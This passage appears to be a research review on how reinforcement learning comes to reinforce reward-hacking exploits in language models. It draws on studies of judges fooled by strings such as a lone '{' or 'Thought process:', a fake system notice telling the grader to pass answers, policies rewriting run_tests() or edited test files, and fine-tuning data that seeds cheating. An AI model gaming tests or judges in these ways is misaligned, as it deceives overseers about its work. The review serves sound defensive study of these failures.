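The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. The reward minus β times the logarithm of the increase in probability must therefore be the same for every output. It follows that each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). If an exploit earns Δr more than the alternative, its odds against that alternative increase by a factor of

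exp(Δr/β)

With β at 0.05 and Δr at 1, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million. An exploit that starts at one in a million ends up with odds of 485 to 1, so the best policy uses it 99.8% of the time. One that starts at one in a trillion ends up at about one in 2,000, even if training finds it and runs forever. Doubling β to 0.1 reduces the factor to about 22,000, so the best policy uses the one-in-a-million exploit only about 2% of the time.

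A longer run overcomes slow exploration but does not raise the cap. However, an exploit rare enough for the cap to matter is usually too rare to find. At 256 rollouts per step, a one-in-a-trillion exploit would take billions of steps to appear once, unless other training made it more likely first.

GRPO also loosens the cap, because it applies the penalty to standardised rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that the reward gap between an accepted and a rejected answer becomes 1/√(s(1 − s)), which is never less than 2, where s is the policy's current acceptance rate. At the same β of 0.05, the odds increase by a factor of at least e^40, and even the one-in-a-trillion exploit would dominate if every other answer were rejected. A value of β that looks strict for raw rewards may therefore constrain the policy very little under GRPO.

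*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that when the evaluator scores every rollout in a group the same, so that the advantage is zero, the KL penalty can still pull the policy back towards the starting model. During a long search, that pull may keep a rare exploit near its original rate. Some trainers omit the penalty. Lyu and colleagues did, so it did not limit the exploits in their runs.

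### When exploits compete with correct answers

An honest answer that the evaluator accepts usually earns as much as an exploit. This changes the result considerably, because the analysis so far has assumed that ordinary answers earn less.

The KL optimum keeps outputs that earn the same reward in the same proportions as in the starting model. Suppose the starting model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and exploits the test once in a million attempts. If the evaluator accepts both and rejects everything else, the optimal policy nearly always solves the problem honestly and uses the exploit at most five times in a million. The cap of 99.8% applies only when honest success is much rarer than the exploit.

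However, training may not reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a real model cannot reach the optimum, a small β can push it to concentrate on a few accepted outputs. Exploits that are short fixed strings, such as the lone "{", might be particularly easy to concentrate on.

Without a penalty, the more common kind of success tends to replace the rarer kind. Rad and colleagues show that when several outputs earn the same reward and each has its own logit, GRPO gradually shifts all the probability to the one that started out most common. A rare exploit should therefore disappear on problems where honest success is frequent, even though the evaluator always accepts it.

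Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what happens when a policy's outputs share weights. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check to score each answer. They divide the policy's responses into correct answers, exploits and rejected answers, and assume that the check accepts every correct answer. The check accepts a share a of all responses, and a share h of the accepted responses are exploits. Training raises a, but the reward does not depend on h.

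Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

a × dh/dt > (1 − h) × da/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards exploits, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass the check. Early in a run the gain may exceed the loss, so a model can improve before it gets worse.

To find out when h grows, Moya and colleagues consider the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the probability of each kind of response. Call these directions C for correct answers, E for exploits and R for rejected ones. The odds of an exploit against a correct answer then grow if

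(E − C)·(C − R) + h|E − C|² > 0

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. For the summariser, learning to cite more might help honest summaries beat uncited ones but help summaries with invented references even more. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with h, so exploits can reinforce their own growth once they are common.

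If each of the three kinds of response had its own logit, the first term would be −1 and the second 2h. Exploits would then become more common relative to correct answers only if they already made up more than half of the accepted responses. Shared weights can move this threshold in either direction. When exploits are extremely rare, hack bias is close to zero and leakage almost entirely determines how their share of accepted responses changes, so that share can rise even though exploits have hardly ever earned a reward.

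Moya and colleagues tested the analysis in simulated one-step decision problems. When exploits initially made up half of the accepted responses, correctness declined throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10%, both reward and correctness improved over the period they recorded.

The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was an exploit. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the exploit was common from the start, this result is evidence about how fast training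 reinforces an exploit, not about how long it takes to find one.

Moya and colleagues prove that the same prompts, responses and scores would appear in the training record whether the accepted answers were all correct or included exploits, so a monitor needs other information about correctness. They got this information by auditing accepted answers, and they added a correction that pushed the model away from the exploits they found. The correction was designed to leave the growth of acceptance unchanged. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

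An evaluator's average error rate is a poor guide to how quickly training will find and reinforce a rare exploit. The simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model gives all wrong answers the same chance of acceptance. Training then eliminates wrong answers as long as the evaluator accepts correct ones more often, and the evaluator's errors only slow this down. But an evaluator that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones on average might accept one particular exploit 95% of the time, more often than it accepts correct answers.

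*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction with incomplete test suites of the kind that developers use. In three families of models, training did not increase the overall share of wrong answers among those that passed. But close to half of the reward given in error went to real bugs, concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

### How much the starting model limits the search

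In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study how far better exploration can make up for a starting model's low propensity to produce an output. They measure the model's coverage with a coefficient, defined as the largest factor by which the best policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of any output. The coefficient is roughly the number of samples needed before a high-reward output appears by chance, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

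Standard methods explore passively, by sampling from the current policy. Active methods seek out informative responses and can need far fewer rewards. But Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method in their framework must still draw at least about as many samples as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. For a one-in-a-million exploit with R at 1 and β at 0.05, that is about a million samples. With active exploration, human raters might not have to score most of those samples, but the model would still have to generate them.

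The proof assumes a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed during training and a learner that gets its information by sampling, so it does not cover a model that reads about the blind spot in its prompt. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues also show that exploring a response step by step can require much less sampling than generating it whole. An exploit that takes three unlikely choices, each with a probability of one in 100, has a propensity of one in a million, but each choice alone turns up about once in 100 attempts. Planning in a chain of thought may bring a similar reduction.

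In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit: if the evaluator gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to write, the average reward can rise only slowly. The time it takes to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the reward raised to the power −1/3. This holds even if the evaluator ranks every pair of answers correctly.

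If ordinary answers all score 0 and exploits score 1, the variance is about pf. Making the exploit 100 times rarer multiplies the theorem's minimum time by about 4.6. The two-outcome model gives a factor of 100, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem sets only a lower limit. The proof assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the extra time needed to sample the exploit. When honest answers already receive varied scores, the variance is high, and the theorem gives little information about how long a rare exploit takes to reinforce. Average reward may then rise quickly while training reinforces only honest answers.

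These results leave open whether reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the starting model lacks, or only changes how often its existing behaviour occurs. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the training methods they examined only change the frequency of existing behaviour. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

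The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate these results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one set, the original model had produced at least one valid argument for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. They concluded that training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

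That conclusion depends on the number of attempts, k. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so they used realistic values such as 128 and 1,024. A test of 1,024 attempts has about a 64% chance of finding an output with a probability of one in 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if the probability is one in a million. The test can't distinguish the rarer output from one that the model never produces, whereas a training run with millions of rollouts can find and reinforce it. If training raised an exploit from one in a million to half of all answers, it would look like new behaviour to a developer, even though the training had only reweighted outputs the model could already produce.

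*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of the diagnosis. Standard training learns nothing from problems that no rollout solves, and these are the problems where a new way of reasoning would help most. The paper nevertheless argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its original limits. It counts a model as having done so if the model starts to solve problems that it could not solve before with the same large number of attempts.

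A curriculum could also help a model learn exploits, if a simple exploit learned early makes a more elaborate one easier to find. *SimHack* found that arranging prompts from easy to hard made reward hacking worse.

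## Whether the starting rate of an exploit predicts when it is learned

If training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy samples it, a developer should be able to predict which exploits the policy will learn by measuring each one's exposure (propensity times acceptance rate) before training begins. Three 2026 studies examined this idea, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, the exploit the policy learned first was nearly always the one with the highest exposure. In the second, a word that initially appeared in about one story in 600 appeared in nearly half after 100 steps. In the third, a policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to begin cheating habitually.

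### Judges that accept empty answers

The first study took its exploits from two earlier papers about language models that judge answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a failed training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, with only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and no reasoning after it, and the judge kept accepting them.

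Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such empty responses to a range of judges. On grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 91% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 54% of the time. On a harder set of problems, Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted a single blank space 58% of the time. These judges still graded ordinary answers well. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

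Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to grade mathematics answers. On answers that a rule-based checker had failed to recognise, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against the judge from before and after fine-tuning, using the judge only for answers that the checker rejected.

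The training reward stayed close to the verdicts of GPT-4o, which served as an independent check, when the policy was trained with the original judge, but diverged from them after about 450 iterations with the fine-tuned judge. The policy had begun to answer with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish. The original judge also accepted such answers when the researchers submitted them directly. Huang and colleagues therefore suggested that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original judge, although writing "{" takes little ability.

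Nobody had trained this policy to produce these strings, so it must have come across them on its own. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, so the policy had about 3.7 million rollouts in which to find them by iteration 450. That is 48 times as many as in one of the 300-step runs by Lyu and colleagues.

### Setting the starting rate by design

Lyu and colleagues combined 13 kinds of exploit from Huang's paper with the reasoning openers from Zhao's, which gave 14 patterns that contain no mathematics. They include a lone "{", the word "True", a fake system notice ordering the grader to pass the answer, and a bare claim that the answer is correct.

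Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of the patterns, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, with 256 rollouts per step, it would produce a match about every 36 steps. Three control runs with no added exploits showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

The researchers therefore raised the propensities directly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages across them, giving each pattern every percentage once, so a pattern's percentage did not depend on how much judges favored it.

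They then sampled each version 4,000 times per set of problems to measure its propensities, and submitted every pattern to each judge as the answer to 471 problems to measure acceptance rates. They recorded the exposures before training. The 36 main runs, including the three controls, used seven judges and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times.

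Exploitation began in 12 runs, all on hard problems. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two, and in five runs it had neither.

The two judges from Huang's paper show why both factors matter. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. In training runs on hard problems from the same three starting policies, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge every time and the original only once, in the run where a pattern's exposure was high enough. Low exposure may therefore explain why the original judge seemed safe in Huang's experiment, without assuming that the policy was unable to exploit it.

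Exposure's advantage was less clear in predicting whether a pattern would be learned at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time. The corresponding figures were 94% for acceptance rate alone and 85% for propensity alone. The design probably understates the importance of propensity, because the doses differed by a factor of only 13. In an ordinary policy, some exploits may be thousands of times more common than others.

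Exposure also predicted the timing. Lyu and colleagues fitted a line to the 12 first onsets on logarithmic scales, and the result is approximately

onset step = 280 / expected rewarded exploits per step

Doubling a pattern's expected number at the start roughly halves the wait before its onset. Each winning pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards by its onset. In the main runs, no pattern was learned if its expected number at the start was below 1.92.

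Almost all of the delay came from the growth phase, which was slower for patterns with lower exposure. Waiting for a first reward added little, because at nearly two rewarded exploits per step, the first usually arrives in the first step or two. The search phase mattered mainly for the original policy, whose exposure was about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that took hold first. The formula would put onset for that policy beyond step 10,000, although this extrapolates far beyond the data.

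### Blocking one exploit and letting two compete

To simulate a developer patching a known blind spot, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern automatically rejected, again recording predictions in advance. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while acceptance rate predicted it in none. Blocking the pattern with the highest acceptance rate did not change which pattern was learned first. Blocking the pattern that had previously been learned first delayed the first onset by only 10 or 20 steps, because another pattern took its place.

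In the run where exposure predicted the wrong winner, the fake system notice, the judge accepted that notice only 30% of the time. The judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the notice had little advantage over them and did not spread.

Six further runs tested the two factors against each other with much less seeding. The researchers added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure was weaker on one of the two factors. Each row of the table covers two runs, and the number after each pattern is its expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

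| Judge | Pattern with higher exposure | Pattern with lower exposure | Predicted onset | Observed onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority (3.3, 3.4) | claim of a proof (1.4, 0.9) | 82, 81 | 60, 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (4.3, 4.6) | "Thought process:" (1.5, 1.2) | 62, 59 | 40, 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of a proof (3.2, 3.7) | fake system notice (1.4, 1.6) | 84, 74 | 60, 50 |

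The judge accepted the less exposed pattern more often in the first two rows, and the policy produced it more often in the third. The more exposed pattern took hold first in all six runs. Every onset came earlier than the central prediction but within the recorded margin of error, a factor of nearly two either way. The two patterns may have spread faster because they were not competing with 12 others.

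The starting rate predicted less well what happened next. In three of the four runs in the first two rows, the second pattern took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Once "{" fills most of a group, the trainer is mainly comparing "{" with itself, and the average reward approaches the judge's acceptance rate for it. "Thought process:" then becomes more common because the judge accepts it more often, provided the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the better-accepted pattern had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the first pattern remained.

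The main limitation of these experiments is that the researchers planted the exploits as fixed strings. An ordinary policy's exploits may vary in wording, depend on the problem and improve with practice. Some judges are also harder to fool. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85% of problems but almost none of the other patterns. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems, so Lyu and colleagues did not train against it.

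### Why exploits did not spread on easy problems

Some patterns never spread on easy problems, even though the expected number of rewarded exploits was as high as 9.4 per step, well above the level at which other patterns spread on hard problems. The judges accepted the exploits equally often in both settings, so the difference must come from the other answers.

Part of the explanation is the size of the advantage, which was about 2.6 times larger for an accepted exploit on hard problems. But the exploit's rejections count as well. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a score for each pattern:

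p × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the propensity, f is the judge's acceptance rate for the pattern, and q is its acceptance rate for all the starting policy's answers. Suppose a judge accepts "{" 63% of the time. On hard problems, where it accepts about 21% of answers, each "{" has an expected advantage of about 1.0. On easy problems, where it accepts about 64%, the expected advantage is slightly below zero, so training on them should not favour "{", however often the policy samples it.

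This score also predicted every first winner in the main and two-pattern runs, and it was better than exposure at predicting which patterns would not spread. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so they may differ in more than difficulty.

### Whether any exploit is too rare

Every pattern that took hold first in the main runs had a starting propensity of at least 0.75%. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) covers lower rates. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to write a story about an ancient forest. The reward included a hidden bonus for any story that contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. The evaluator always detected the word, so the acceptance rate was 100% and exposure equalled propensity.

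| Hidden word | Share of stories before training | Expected number among the first 128 rollouts | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that a low starting rate delays an exploit but does not prevent it, so there is no "rarity floor". Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling meant the exploit was learned three to five steps sooner. The company suggests that below that rate, an early search phase takes up most of the time.

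The claim is true in that a policy will eventually sample anything with a probability above zero. But the experiment doesn't test exploits rare enough for this to take long. A rate of 0.16% is about 14 times the combined rate of all 14 patterns in the original policy of Lyu and colleagues. An exploit with a rate of one in a million would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing among the 12,800 stories in a 100-step run.

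Even "Tuesday" would turn up about once every five steps, at 128 stories per step, so most of its delay must again have come from slow growth. It may also have spread slowly because it was harder to fit into the stories. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, but the model had to write different kinds of stories to include "Tuesday". Nine of the other words that the company tracked changed in frequency by more than five percentage points, including "iron", which rose by 20.

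The starting rates are also less precise than they look. They match one, two, three, ten and 50 occurrences in 640 stories. If Prime Intellect did use 640 stories, the rate for "Tuesday" comes from a single story, and the true rate could plausibly be several times higher or many times lower.

### When an easy task does not protect against exploits

In a second set of experiments, Prime Intellect kept the hidden word, "silver", the same and varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to write short texts under rules such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. When the model scored points only for meeting every rule, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" reached half of the texts by step 38. When only the easiest rule counted, the model succeeded from the start, and "silver" took 47 steps to reach half of the texts. It took longest, 77 steps, when the model earned partial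 credit for seven rules and could gradually improve.

Prime Intellect explains this as competition between two rewards. If all the texts in a group get the same visible score, because the task is either too hard or already solved, only the hidden word can make their rewards differ. If the visible score still varies, much of the update goes towards improving the text.

The results suggest that a safeguard could backfire. When the company added a rule against using the letter "v", the word "silver" spread more readily even though it broke the rule, apparently because the rule made the visible task harder and left the model with less to gain from working on it. Instructing the model not to write about metals also made the takeover happen earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. But the experiments seem to include few repeated runs, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.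 Two apparently similar set-ups without such instructions reached the halfway mark at steps 58 and 64.

The two experiments rewarded exploits differently, which may explain why the result for the easiest task seems to contradict the finding that exploits did not spread on easy problems. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit replaced the solution and earned no more than an accepted honest answer, so a policy that already solved the problem had little to gain from it. In the other experiment, the word "silver" earned a bonus on top of the score for the text, so even a perfect text could score higher by including it.

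Whether mastering the task keeps a model from learning an exploit therefore depends on the blind spot. A summariser that already writes excellent summaries may gain no reward by faking a whole summary, but it could still gain some by adding an unsupported citation if raters reward each extra citation.

### An exploit in programming tasks

The third study builds on an earlier experiment with programming problems. Its prompts told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. The researchers deliberately let the submitted code replace that function, a flaw similar to mistakes developers can make when building training environments. A model could therefore write its own version of run_tests() that passed any solution.

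The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, with its reasoning mode turned off. Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. At 256 responses per step, that is about one every four steps. In every run, exploits outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, at step 200, the model exploited the flaw on about 79% of new problems, while models trained without the flaw almost never did.

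Some versions of run_tests() did nothing, some printed the results without checking them, and others checked only a few easy cases. The policy may have found the exploit partly by accident, since programmers often write tests alongside their code. It learned the exploit quickly, whereas EleutherAI's larger Qwen 3 models learned a different set of exploits slowly or not at all. The type of model alone evidently does not determine how readily reinforcement learning finds an exploit.

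The exploit could also become more common without being rewarded directly. In one variation, the researchers excluded every successful exploit from the updates. The policy still learned to write its own run_tests() more often, including alongside correct solutions, and successful exploits rose to 0.9% of responses. When the researchers penalised the exploits instead, the rate stayed near zero.

### What else changes the onset

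*SimHack* repeats this set-up on a much larger scale, with 305 runs on the run_tests() flaw. Another 20 runs use a flaw that lets a program pass by storing the answers to the examples in the prompt. The policies are Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A program earns full reward if it solves the problem or satisfies the flawed check. The onset is the first step at which at least half of all rollouts are exploits.

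The starting rate gave some information about onset, but a policy with a higher rate could take much longer to reach onset. One possible reason is that common exploits are not always the ones that spread. In the runs with visible examples, many of the programs that passed only the examples were simply incorrect solutions. Programs that clearly stored the answers were much rarer at first but eventually dominated. A count of everything that fools the evaluator may therefore give little information about the exploit that will take over.

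Other parts of the training recipe changed the timing of onset even when the starting policy was the same. Onset tended to come earlier with 32 or 64 rollouts per problem instead of 16, and also when the policy was given easy problems first. The researchers suggest that easy-first ordering puts the hardest problems together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the exploits. Lowering the learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ seems to have prevented onset during the runs.

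The paper's main contribution is a simulator, also called SimHack, that predicts onset without doing the planned training run. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the policy will produce a correct solution, an exploit or something else. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of responses and updates these probabilities. It calculates the size of each update using effects learned from real runs, including how much rewarding an exploit on one problem raises the probability of exploits on others.

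The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight new recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When they used five real runs of a recipe to predict another five runs of the same recipe, the error was 23.5%. The two sets of five differed only by chance, so this error indicates how much luck affects the onset.

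The researchers also designed a set of prompt orders by hand, used the simulator to pick four, and tested these in real training. The average onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. Two of the ordinary orders, one with easy problems first and one with exploit-prone problems first, might be expected to hasten exploitation, so the improvement over a random order alone could be smaller. The policies trained with the selected orders also solved slightly more problems honestly before the onset.

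### How the three results fit together

The studies differ in several ways that affect when an exploit appears to take hold.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Prime Intellect | *SimHack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B and 4B |
| Onset | 5-point rise in accepted exploits, confirmed at the next check | word in half of rollouts | half of rollouts are exploits |
| Starting propensity | seeded at 0.3% to 4% per pattern; about 0.01% in total without seeding | 0.16% to 84% | varies; 0.09% for Qwen3-4B in the earlier experiment |
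| Rollouts per step | 256 | 128 | 128 to 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | mostly 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reward for an exploit | same as an accepted answer | bonus on top of the task score | same as a correct program |

The definition of onset explains part of the disagreement about timing, because the time to a small fixed rise depends more on the starting rate than the time to a high threshold does. If an exploit's share of responses grows by a constant percentage at each step, rising by five percentage points takes about 2.4 times as long from a start of 0.75% as from 3.75%, while reaching 50% takes only about 1.6 times as long. The definition doesn't explain the whole effect that Lyu and colleagues measured, since an onset time inversely proportional to exposure would differ by a factor of five between these starting rates.

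Their data do not rule out a logarithmic relationship either. They compared onset with a formula that depends on the logarithm of the propensity and on how far the exploit's acceptance rate exceeds the average. Its rank correlation with onset was 0.73, against 0.84 in magnitude for exposure. That difference is not decisive, because there were only 14 onsets, all from patterns that were fairly common at the start.

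The data from Prime Intellect cover a wider range of starting rates and suggest that the relationship between starting rate and onset changes across that range. Between 7.81% and 1.56%, a fivefold drop in the starting rate delayed the onset from 11 steps to 18, which is roughly consistent with constant percentage growth. From 1.56% to 0.16%, a tenfold drop delayed it from 18 steps to more than 100. Constant percentage growth would give about 30 steps, and an inverse relationship would give 180. At the lowest rates, most of the early steps contain no example of the exploit.

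The formula from Lyu and colleagues also does not carry over to other recipes. For the run_tests() exploit, which Qwen3-4B produced about 0.23 times per step at the start, it predicts an onset near step 1,300, but the actual onset came at about step 80 to 100. The higher learning rate in the programming experiments is one likely reason, although the learning rates are not directly comparable because those experiments trained a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. Spillover between problems may be another. A developer can thus use exposure to rank exploits within one recipe, but would need earlier runs with a similar recipe to predict when each exploit will be learned.

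### Where search is the limit and where competition is

Exploration limits how fast a policy learns an exploit when an entire run would contain only a handful of rewarded examples. The original policy of Lyu and colleagues was in this position, with about one matching response every 36 steps even before excluding those that were rejected. A larger batch can remove this limit. A policy with the same propensity would produce a matching response in most steps if it drew 8,192 rollouts per step, as Huang and colleagues did. Although that batch is 32 times as large, the exploit would not necessarily spread 32 times as fast, because the trainer averages the update over the batch and each response counts for less.

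Once exploits appear in most steps, their spread depends more on how much reward the other answers get. This is why highly exposed patterns failed to spread on easy problems, and probably why the order of the problems mattered so much in *SimHack*. Wang and colleagues also link the widely varying onsets of their bonus features to how each feature was entangled with the real task. It still helps to make an exploit rarer, but it also helps to give the policy problems it can solve honestly, provided the exploit gets no more reward than a solution.

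To tell which limit applies, a developer has to measure the exploit's starting rate, which is difficult when the exploit is so rare that the model might not find it. If an exploit is missing from all 4,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, at 95% confidence. That is close to the 0.09% starting rate at which Qwen3-4B learned to replace run_tests() within 100 steps. Showing with the same confidence that an exploit is rarer than one in a million would take about three million samples.

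EleutherAI tried to estimate low exploit rates with fewer samples. It started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, counted the exploits that followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to begin that way on its own. At the first checkpoint of a model being fine-tuned on exploits, this method gave a rate of about three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000. The method missed most early exploits, which came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code.

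The change in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, EleutherAI perfectly separated six cases in which exploits would later exceed 10% of responses from ten in which they would not. However, most of these comparisons were easy because they were between a model trained on examples of exploits and models trained on other data. EleutherAI has not yet tried the method during reinforcement learning.

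## How exploits become likely before any reward is given

An exploit can become more likely after a developer has measured its starting rate and before the evaluator has ever rewarded it. This can happen when the model trains on another model's answers or on documents about reward hacking, earns rewards for a related exploit, or works from code that another agent wrote.

### Exploits in the fine-tuning data

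Before reinforcement learning, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Even a few examples of an exploit can raise its propensity a great deal. In the two-outcome model, suppose a share c of the examples are exploits. Fine-tuning then moves the logit of an exploit with propensity p in proportion to

c − p

The plain policy gradient changes an exploit's log-odds in proportion to Δp(1 − p), where p is the exploit's probability and Δ is its extra reward. Fine-tuning changes them in proportion to c − p, where c is the share of training examples that contain the exploit. If p is one in a million, c is 1.2% and Δ is 1, the fine-tuning update is about 12,000 times as large at the same learning rate. Fine-tuning keeps raising the exploit's probability until the exploit is about as common in the model's answers as in the examples.

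*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which nobody put the exploits into the data on purpose. The task is the Countdown number game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both, so it can pass by changing the target or by making the test always return "True". Only the test result affects the reward, but the researchers also check each answer against the original problem.

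They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. Following common practice, they kept every solution that passed the test. This removed honest failures but kept the exploits, which made up about 1.2% (roughly 190) of the remaining 15,599 examples.

Without fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to exploit the test during reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. These six models still almost never cheated at the start, but several began to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up exploiting the test on 96% of problems.

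To check whether the exploits were responsible, the researchers removed them from the examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again in the same way. The model hardly exploited the test at any point in the run, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other condition.

A starting rate of 1.2% gives about three exploits in every 256 rollouts, which leaves almost no search phase. The models may also have learned from the examples to cheat on problems they could not solve, as the teacher did. GRPO reinforces exploits most strongly on those problems, where honest attempts fail.

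In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Models trained on the smallest share were the slowest to start cheating. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the 5% share and roughly 50% with the larger shares.

The examples did not have this effect on every model. Llama 3.1 8B almost never exploited the test, even after fine-tuning on the 1.2% mixture, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

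The examples also influenced which exploit a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found an exploit without examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. But on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated mostly by copying expected results from the visible tests, which neither stage of training had taught it to do. A monitoring model flagged 38% of its passing solutions as cheating after both stages, compared with 3% for the original model.

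### Documents that discuss exploits

Training on text can also make a model more likely to use an exploit, even if the text contains no example of it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports a preliminary experiment at Anthropic with two sets of generated documents. One set describes Anthropic's model Claude as often gaming its reward, and the other describes it as never doing so. Neither set demonstrates the behaviour. The researchers trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other, then tested them on new tasks.

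The first set raised the rate of reward hacking in a version of Claude Haiku from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. The tasks included some, such as writing a glowing product review, where the line between compliance and cheating is unclear. The documents had a larger effect on the model's written reasoning. The share of Haiku's answers containing reasoning about how to get a high reward rose from 0.1% to 4.5% after the first set, but only to 0.3% after the second.

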